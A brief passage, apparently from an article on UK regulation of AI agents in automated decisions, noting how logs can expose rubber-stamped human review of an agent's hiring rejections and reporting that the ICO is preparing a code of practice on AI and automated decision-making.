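Records can at least expose the worst cases. If the log shows that the manager rejected 250 applicants in four minutes, each one got about a second, which is too short for a review. At two minutes each, it is much harder to tell whether the manager read every CV and agreed with the agent or only opened each file and looked at the score.

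The ICO may say more about agents soon. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has also asked companies how they handle automated decisions by agents, and will use their answers in the code. The code won't be law in itself, but the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law. The code had not been published by mid-November.
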